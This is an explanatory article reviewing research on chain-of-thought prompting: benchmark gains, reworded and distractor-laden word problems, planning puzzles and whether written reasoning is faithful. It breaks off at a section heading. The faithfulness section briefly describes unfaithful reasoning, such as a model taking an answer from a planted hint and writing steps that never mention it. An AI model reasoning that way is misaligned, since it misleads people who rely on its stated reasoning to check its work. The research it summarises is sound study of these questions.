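# Chain-of-thought prompting on trick and reworded questions

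## What chain-of-thought prompting is and how questions are reworded to test it

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers at Google named the technique in January 2022, and their results on school arithmetic were so strong that many people thought it would fix poor reasoning in general. Later research found that written steps help a good deal on some questions and hardly at all on others. When a question resembles a familiar one but differs in a detail, a model can write several tidy steps and still give the answer to the familiar question.

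People use "chain of thought" loosely for three different things: adding an instruction or examples to a prompt, training a model to reason at length without being asked, and checking whether the reasoning a model writes is what produced its answer. A finding about one of these often does not apply to the others.

### Steps before the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and whatever it has already written. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x and an output y of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is

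p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct answers from chains of thought. A direct answer contains only the tokens of the answer, which for 1854 might be "185" and "4". A chain of thought puts other tokens first, as in "1856 minus 2 equals 1854". The model then predicts the final number from text that includes these steps, so intermediate results can influence the answer, though this isn't guaranteed.

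*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares direct answering with chain-of-thought prompting on a school problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more; how many does it have? Answering directly, the model gave 27. With chain-of-thought prompting, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained after lunch and that 3 + 6 = 9, and it answered 9.

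Both prompts opened with a different, solved problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The direct prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts are few-shot, meaning they include a few solved examples and the model continues the pattern. Zero-shot prompting gives no examples, only an instruction such as "think step by step". Neither method changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training.

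### The results of 2022

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems on which even the largest models of the time did badly. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the test problems when the examples in its prompt showed only answers, and 56.9% when it was given eight worked examples. With the same change, OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, improved from 15.6% to 46.9%.

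Chain-of-thought prompting made small models less accurate. An 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, and a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. Their chains of thought were fluent but illogical. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters, but their own figures suggest a less strict threshold, since PaLM at 62 billion parameters rose from 9.6% to 29.9%. The effect also depended on how hard the problem was. On problems that take a single operation, the large GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

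"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested whether the examples had to contain actual reasoning before the answer. LaMDA at 137 billion parameters scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It did no better than with direct answers when the examples replaced the steps with a row of dots, which added tokens without reasoning (6.4%), or put the reasoning after the answer, too late to affect it (6.1%).

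The finding about model size applies to prompting, and small models have since improved through training. *TinyGSM* (2023) raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 44.6% to 68.2%, well above PaLM's 2022 score, by training it further on synthetic word problems with solutions written as short computer programs.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They began the model's answer with the words "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. Then they ran the model again on the resulting text, adding a phrase that prompted the final answer. The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, at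 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith.

Accuracy on MultiArith depended on the wording of the added phrase. "Let's think" on its own reached only 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5%, about the same as with no added phrase.

Commonsense questions showed no such gain, and the results on one set revealed a weakness in the comparison, which can depend on the phrase used to draw out the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated inferences, Kojima and colleagues recorded 12.7% for direct answers and 54.8% with steps. When they used the plainer phrase "The answer is" to draw out the final answer, the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%. This turned a 42-point gain into a 2-point loss, almost entirely because the direct-answer score rose.

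### Reasoning models and the trouble with direct answers

Reasoning models write out their reasoning step by step without needing a chain-of-thought prompt. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Developers make such models mostly by reinforcement learning. The model writes out long reasoning while attempting problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

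Telling a reasoning model to think step by step is therefore close to redundant. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that the instruction produced marginal gains and increased response time by 20 to 80%. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that it did not help four reasoning models on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, but helped slightly on questions that require recalling a fact. A null result like the one on MATH is not evidence against written reasoning itself, because the models reasoned in writing with and without the instruction.

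The same problem affects models that are supposed to answer directly. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. When they told 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. The researchers then forced direct answers by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. The most accurate of 36 models gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting when direct answers were only requested, and 16.0 points when they were forced. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) adds that switching off a model's built-in reasoning works fairly well on true-or-false questions, but less well as the range of possible answers widens.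 According to Ariel and colleagues, flagship models no longer offer that option. A reported gain from chain of thought therefore means little unless we know how the researchers obtained the direct answers.

### Five ways to reword a question

A model may answer a well-known question correctly because it worked out the answer or because it had seen the question before. To tell these apart, researchers change the question and see what happens to the answer. The examples here illustrate the main kinds of change with invented edits to the cafeteria problem, whose answer is 9.

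| Kind of edit | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence | "Five of the new apples are smaller than the rest." | Still 9 |
| Changed numbers | "The cafeteria had 31 apples…" | 17, by the same method |
| Changed condition | "…and ordered 6 more, which arrive tomorrow. How many does it have today?" | 3; adding the 6 is now a mistake |
| Hidden constraint | "A box holds 4 apples. How many boxes do the 9 apples need?" | 3, because boxes come whole; division gives 2.25 |
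| Planted hint | "My teacher thinks the answer is 27." | Still 9 |

Adding the irrelevant sentence, planting the hint and renaming the cafeteria are all answer-preserving edits. An irrelevant sentence that looks relevant is called a distractor. Hints can be subtler than the teacher's. For example, *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) mentions reordered multiple-choice options alongside suggested wrong answers.

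The other three are answer-changing edits, because the familiar answer or method no longer works. New numbers are the mildest case, since the original method still works. A changed condition makes that method fail, though most of the wording stays the same. A hidden constraint is an unstated condition that determines the answer. A model that responds to any of these with the solution to the original problem has made a recall error.

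Each kind of edit reveals a fault that the other misses. A model that had memorised "9" would pass every answer-preserving edit and fail every answer-changing one. A model that adds or subtracts every number it is given would get the 31-apple version right but the version with five small apples wrong. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They define an adversarial example as an edit that changes the model's answer but not the right answer. A contrast set is a group of small edits that typically do change the right answer, and experts write them without checking which ones a particular model gets wrong. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original questions.

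### Why both versions need a score

A single accuracy figure can hide the effect of an edit completely. Suppose three models each answer 100 original questions and an edited version of each, with these invented results:

| Model | Originals right | Edited versions right | Pairs with both right | Accuracy on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 45 | 43 | 70% |
| B | 70 | 70 | 66 | 70% |
| C | 45 | 45 | 43 | 45% |

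Models A and B look equally good on overall accuracy, but the edits lower A's accuracy by 50 points and don't lower B's. If only the edited versions are scored, models A and C look alike, even though C couldn't do the arithmetic before the edits either.

The column for pairs follows a measure that Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency, which gives a model credit only if it answers every version in a group correctly. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives an example with two plant genera, where one question asks which has more species and the other asks which has fewer. A model that has learned to associate one of the names with "more" gets the first right and the second wrong, so it gets no credit for the pair. The separate scores are still needed to distinguish A from C, which tie on this measure.

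To test chain-of-thought prompting this way, researchers score a model's direct answers and its step-by-step answers on both the original and the edited questions, which gives four scores. If the steps help on the originals but not on the edited versions, they are probably helping the model carry out a familiar routine rather than use what the question says. But some edits, such as larger numbers or an extra condition, make a question harder in its own right, so a drop in score doesn't prove memorisation. Gardner and colleagues also point out that no contrast set covers every nearby question, so a model can do well on one and still have faults that it didn't reveal.

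### Faithful reasoning and correct reasoning

All of these scores evaluate the model's answer, not whether the written steps show how the model reached it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

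Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Reasoning can be right or wrong, and in either case it can be faithful or not. The cafeteria problem again supplies invented examples:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning right** | The model writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9 because of those sums. | The model writes the same sums, but the 9 came from a memorised copy of the problem. |
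| **Reasoning wrong** | The model writes 3 + 6 = 10, and answers 10 because of that slip. | The model takes 27 from a hint, then writes faulty sums that end in 27 and never mentions the hint. |

The two cells in the top row contain the same text, so readers can't tell them apart. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure its faithfulness. They also rule out using answer keys, because an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong answer is still faithful. In line with this, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and answer correctness across several datasets and models.

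A correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct answers on GSM8K, including one to a problem about 36 sunbathing penguins. A third go for a swim, another third go into a cave, and the problem asks how many are left. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins, then answered 12 without subtracting the two groups from the total. The answer was correct only because the number left also happens to be 12. The flaw is visible in the written reasoning, but it doesn't show whether that reasoning was faithful to how the model reached its answer.

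Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as planting hints or altering the reasoning steps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness and reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because, they argue, any explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample.

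Causal dependence, the degree to which changing the written steps changes the answer, is one part of faithfulness and is easier to define than the whole. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which the prompt can influence the answer, one through the written steps and one that bypasses them. If the prompt influences the answer only by the second route, the steps have no effect on it. Reasoning can be unfaithful even when causal dependence is high. For example, the teacher's 27 might lead the model to write a bad sum and then read its answer off that sum. Correcting the sum would change the answer, but the written reasoning would still be unfaithful because it leaves out the teacher's influence.

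## Ordinary benchmarks: how much step-by-step answers add

On standard test sets, writing out steps raises accuracy a lot on questions that need calculation or formal logic, but only slightly on most others. This is probably because steps help a model carry out a method much more than they help it choose the right one. Trick questions cause errors by leading the model to choose the wrong method.

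### Why writing steps can help

Most language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. A transformer runs all its layers once for each token it writes, so it does roughly the same amount of processing per token whether the question is easy or hard. Writing out steps adds a pass for every extra token, beyond the one or two passes that produce a direct answer, and lets the model read its earlier results from the text instead of working everything out at once.

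Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups a hundred times. To give the ball's final position directly, a model has to combine all hundred swaps in a single pass. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, each step requires only the current position and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much intermediate steps can add to what a transformer with ideal parameters can compute as its input grows. Earlier work had shown that without these steps, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The number of gates in such a circuit may grow with the input, but the longest path through it may not. Tracking the ball through any number of swaps is outside TC⁰, assuming a widely believed conjecture.

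The benefit of writing out steps depends on how many the transformer may write for an input of n tokens. It gains little from about log n steps, but with a number proportional to n, it can track the ball or simulate any other machine with a finite number of states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, meaning those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

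Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of such results, that nobody has yet proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. They also regard the link between these theorems and the behaviour of trained models as a central open problem. The theorems describe what a model could do with the extra steps under some setting of its parameters, but a trained model with room for many steps may still produce useless ones.

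The content of the extra tokens does seem to matter. In 2022 a row of dots in place of reasoning gave no benefit, and Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found something similar in newer models. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, then paired short answers with ones that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the longer answers of 13 reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate, which is practically no difference. Length did help a few models, including five small ones trained by DeepSeek on R1's output, whose accuracy rose by 1.9 points. In those five, the longer answers that beat their shorter partners tended to contain more checking. Extra restating and elaboration made no difference.

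### Large gains on maths and logic

To measure how much step-by-step answers help, Sprague and colleagues collected other people's results and then ran their own tests. They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers on the same model and dataset. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons. When a paper tried several prompts of one kind, they used the best-performing one.

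On average, chain-of-thought prompting added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or keeping track of objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues do not count that difference as an improvement, because writing steps takes more computation, and a fair comparison would let the direct method use the same amount, for example by combining answers to several prompts. Some of the other tasks that did benefit also turned out to involve calculation, such as a navigation task that requires counting paces.

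A review like this depends on what the original researchers chose to test and publish. The second part of the study avoids that problem by testing 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. The main comparison used no worked examples. The table gives average accuracy across the models.

| Kind of question | Direct answer | With steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
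| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Step-by-step answers can help a model a great deal on one dataset and not at all on another. With them, GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 95.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but slipped from 87.3% to 86.5% on CommonsenseQA. One CommonsenseQA question asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer, a waterfall, requires no calculation.

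The mathematics row probably understates the gain. It includes GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, on which every model scored between 18% and 29% with or without steps. Random guessing among four options would score about as well, so GPQA could hardly have shown an effect in either direction. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics rises to about 37 points.

Most of the 4.2-point gain on knowledge questions also came from calculation. That row includes MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions in both datasets by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. On MMLU, questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. On the rest, direct answers were almost exactly as accurate as answers with steps.

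Sorting by equals signs only roughly separates questions that call for calculation from questions that don't. The models wrote many of the signs themselves, so the sorting depends partly on how a model happened to answer and can't be fully done in advance. Among the non-mathematical questions, the researchers found no feature that predicted when step-by-step answers would help.

### Planning and execution

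Solving a word problem takes a plan, which turns the text into quantities and relations, and execution, which computes the result. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, 48 is 120% of the true number, so the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2. Executing it gives 40.

To find out whether the steps improve planning or execution, Sprague and colleagues had models write their plans in a formal language, using short Python programs for mathematics and logical formulas for logic puzzles. They then tried three ways of executing the plan: the model gave the answer straight after the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or the researchers ran the plan through outside software, such as a Python interpreter.

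For many datasets and models, most of the gain appeared only when the model worked through its plan in writing instead of answering as soon as it had one. This was especially true for problems with a lot of arithmetic. Outside software did better still in most settings, even though the researchers gave no credit for mathematical plans it could not read. They call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

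Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, separated the two abilities more directly by testing four versions of each problem. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. In the first version, the model solves the whole problem and answers 10. In the second, it calculates 12 × (50/60) without seeing the story. In the third, it writes that expression without calculating it. In the fourth, letters replace the numbers, so the right expression is x × (y/60) and there is nothing to calculate. The researchers tested each version with and without step-by-step answers on four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

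| Task | Average gain from steps, in points |
|---|---|
| Solve the whole problem | 62.8 |
| Calculate a given expression | 58.7 |
| Write the expression with numbers | 17.6 |
| Write the expression with letters | 6.7 |

When they answered directly, the models were already better at writing expressions than at calculating them. Cheng and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, while it answered very simple problems in one pass. Signs of the operation, such as addition or subtraction, appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers followed in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. When the researchers copied the activity for "x − y" into a problem that called for 5 + 3, the answer changed from 8 to 2. This shows that, on problems this simple, the model had determined the operation before it produced any text.

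If steps mainly help with execution, a model that misreads a trick question should carry out the wrong plan as well as it would the right one. For example, a model that takes "overstated by 20%" to mean "subtract 20%" will correctly calculate 48 × 0.8 = 38.4. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake, but noticing that the answer includes a fraction of a person might.

The prediction has limits, because steps can help with reading if the model uses them to restate a condition or check its answer. The 17.6-point gain for writing expressions with numbers suggests that this sometimes happens. Cheng and colleagues offer a rival explanation for poor results on reworded problems, arguing that a model may understand the new problem but get the arithmetic wrong. To tell a misreading from an arithmetic error, researchers need to look at the expression the model set up as well as its final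 answer.

### Higher averages, less consistent answers

Most of these studies score one answer per question. Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times with each of three prompts. They used GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA covering biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking, another told it to think step by step, and the third did not specify how to answer.

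The online summary *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* reports that the step-by-step prompt generally beat the direct one on average for the five models without built-in reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.7. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Step-by-step responses took 5 to 15 seconds longer, an increase of 35% to 600%.

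The results changed when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right all 25 times. With chain-of-thought prompting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still improved, by 10.1 points, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The other models got worse, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 points.

The average score can rise while the number of perfect scores falls, because a single mistake in 25 attempts rules out a perfect score. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it gets all 25 right with probability p²⁵. Suppose step-by-step answers lower p on an easy question from 0.99 to 0.95 and raise it on a hard question from 0.2 to 0.5. The average over the two questions goes up by 13 points, but the chance of a perfect score on the easy question drops from 78% to 28%, and the hard question still has almost no chance of one. Meincke and colleagues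 interpret their results in much the same way, saying that the prompt helped on difficult questions and introduced occasional errors on easy ones.

The three reasoning models gained little or nothing from step-by-step prompting. On average, o3-mini improved by 2.9 points and o4-mini by 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3 points, and 13.1 on the all-25 measure. The prompting also added 10 to 20 seconds per question.

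In the third condition, where models were left to answer as they chose, many of those without built-in reasoning wrote out some steps anyway, and telling them to think step by step made little difference. Part of the measured gain therefore came from lower scores when models were told to answer directly. The comparison may also understate the gain, because the researchers requested direct answers but did not force them.

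### Models that write steps unasked

Prompting a model to reason step by step can stop helping even when the steps themselves still help. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the prompt's effect on GSM8K problems with three models: Mathstral, which its developers tuned for mathematics, and two general models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They gave each model the problem alone, with "Let's think step by step", or after 1 to 16 worked examples drawn at random from GSM8K's training set.

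| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Llama gained 14 points from the phrase, possibly because without it the model sometimes answered before working through the problem. When asked how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after a spill, Llama opened with "16 liters", reasoned its way to the correct 15, then continued and returned to 16. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and gave the answer last. The phrase added only 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen, which usually worked this way without it.

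Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower with the worked examples. Pushkin and colleagues think that examples in someone else's style distract a model that has its own way of setting out a solution. In support of this, Mathstral scored up to 85.5% when the examples were its own solutions. The style of an example can also distort the scoring. After one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in GSM8K's own format, and 86.9% when the researchers had Qwen state the final number from the same solutions.

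These results come from three fairly small 2024 models on a single test, so they can't settle what happens with frontier models. Ariel and colleagues covered far more models and measured the effect of the written steps as well as that of the prompt. When they merely requested direct answers on MATH-500, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting barely depended on how capable a model was, rising by 0.03 points for each extra point of direct-answer accuracy. When they forced direct answers, the gain rose by 1.07 points for each extra point, so the stronger models in this group depended more on written steps in mathematics.

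The gain from step-by-step answers still depends on the kind of question. On HotpotQA, where the answer combines facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of 0.7 points, the same as the difference Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks.

### Worked examples in planning problems

In 2024 it was unclear whether worked examples could teach a model a general procedure or only helped with problems that closely resembled them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) using Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges labelled blocks one at a time. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. They used 261 such problems, with stacks of up to 20 blocks, and prompts ranging from very general to very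 specific.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify each action, for any planning puzzle | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a method for all Blocksworld problems | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of exactly this kind of stacking problem | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

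Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples and had not learned a procedure. The table only partly supports this. General advice barely helped, but a method that works for all of Blocksworld helped a great deal, and Claude did better with it than with the closely matched examples. The stronger evidence for their conclusion is that accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, even though the method stayed the same.

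Arithmetic gave a similar result. The researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to simplify expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. It failed on long ones, even though it got all 118 possible one-step calculations right when asked for them separately. Errors in the individual calculations therefore didn't cause the failures, and writing out steps evidently helped with execution only up to a point.

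Newer models have surpassed the earlier planning results. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning tasks, with two worked examples from other kinds of puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. On Blocksworld, where the largest tasks had 477 blocks, Gemini solved 34 of 45 tasks and the program solved 29. The improvement comes more from training than from prompting. On the same 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5, a reasoning model, solved 205.

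Familiarity with the puzzles may still explain some of this. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only to 231, but in its written reasoning it consistently recognised Blocksworld from the structure alone. It never recognised four of the other puzzles, yet it lost only seven tasks across those four, so recognition can't be the whole explanation.

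Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that changing a puzzle can make a model's plans less efficient without lowering the share of problems it solves. Gemini 3 Pro had to collect particular blocks from many towers and stack them in order. It solved about 58% of the problems whether each tower held one of these blocks or two. With two per tower, clearing and stacking one block at a time no longer gives the shortest plan, and Gemini's valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

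## School arithmetic with an irrelevant sentence added

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a word problem doesn't change the calculation, but it makes the planning harder because the model has to leave out a number that isn't needed. Written steps help mostly with carrying out the calculation, so they should protect only partly against this kind of edit. Tests on models from 2022 to 2024 support this. Some newer models rarely make these mistakes, and researchers disagree about how many of the older models' answers were really mistakes, since a careful reader might take some of the added sentences as relevant.

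### The first tests, in 2023

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence at a time to 100 GSM8K problems. They chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. The added sentence gives her mother's monthly rent as $10. Codex, an early OpenAI model, worked through the problem in writing, subtracted the rent as well and answered $66.

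Shi and colleagues tested each of four prompting methods on 4,000 edited problems, with and without the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." All four methods led the model to produce intermediate steps. One gave a single worked example, and another gave only "Let's think step by step". Least-to-most prompting had the model split the problem into smaller questions and answer them in order. Program prompting had it write Python code, which an interpreter then ran.

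| Method | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence added | Same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Python program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% |

With program prompting, the interpreter did the arithmetic, so the fall of nearly 29 points must have come from programs that set up the wrong calculation. The program for Lucy's problem, for instance, subtracted the rent.

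The instruction recovered at best about a quarter of the lost accuracy. A worked example containing an irrelevant sentence (about peaches in a problem about apples) helped about as much, raising the score to 76.8%. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer helped more, raising the score to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the edited problems, at least one of the 20 solutions was right. So Codex could usually solve the problem, but the extra sentence made it less likely to succeed on any one attempt.

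An irrelevant sentence could also lead to a wrong answer without being used in the calculation. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that last two months each, so a year's supply costs $48. When Shi and colleagues added a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, Codex left the neighbour out of its calculation but multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, failing to account for each bar lasting two months.

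With one worked example, Codex solved every edited version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This measure is strict, like Meincke and colleagues' all-25 score, because the sample held about 40 versions of each problem.

Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they were on the same topic as the problem. Codex scored 63.1% with those and 80.7% with sentences on another topic, such as someone's shoe size. Mentioning a relative or neighbour of the main character also lowered accuracy, while the size of the irrelevant number mattered less. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found that irrelevant text lowered reasoning models' accuracy more when it was more similar to the problem, and that the models reasoned at greater length as their accuracy fell.

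### GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp

The best-known results come from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Apple. The team worried that GSM8K had become so popular that its test questions had leaked into training data. They turned 100 of the questions into templates, with slots for the names and numbers and conditions on what could fill them, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each template to make 5,000 new problems, also called GSM-Symbolic, and tested 25 models.

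Changing only the names and numbers had a modest effect. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the 100 original questions and 94.9% on the new versions, while Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of the open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and when they allowed for this, half of those 8 changes were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had already conceded, in response to similar criticism, that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They reject those assumptions because they think anyone who truly understands a problem should solve every renamed version of it, so any variation is a bad sign.

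The irrelevant sentences produced much larger drops, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-test those. For this second set, GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement to the templates that looks relevant but requires no operation. In the example that most accounts of the work repeat, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The problem asks how many he has, and the answer is

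44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both wrote out the three days in order and got 88 for Sunday. Their arithmetic was right at every step, but both subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's count (88 − 5 = 83) and so reached a total of 44 + 58 + 83 = 185.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
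| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported drops in accuracy of "up to 65%". That figure is in percentage points, and it fits Microsoft's Phi-3-mini if the drop is measured from the model's 83.7% score on the full GSM8K test.

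Every score in the table comes from chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contained an instruction to solve the problems step by step, eight worked examples, and "Let's think step by step" as the opening of the model's own answer. Scores therefore dropped even with the method that is supposed to prevent such errors. The scores of the two o1 models, both reasoning models, dropped less than the others but still by a good deal.

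Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to fix the failure by changing the worked examples. In one experiment, they showed the model eight solved versions of the problem it had to solve, changing only the numbers and leaving out the irrelevant statement. Some models' scores barely changed. Others, which had done worse on ordinary problems, improved a great deal, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not explain why. In another experiment, the eight examples came from other GSM-NoOp problems, and each solution ignored the irrelevant statement. Llama 3 8B scored the same as before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

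They concluded that neither examples nor fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of problem) would easily fix the weakness. Their evidence on fine-tuning is weak, because they trained a model only on problems where the extra clause did affect the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, trained models on problems with strong distractors and found that the models then handled distractors better, even in problems unlike those in training.

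### Direct answers and written steps compared

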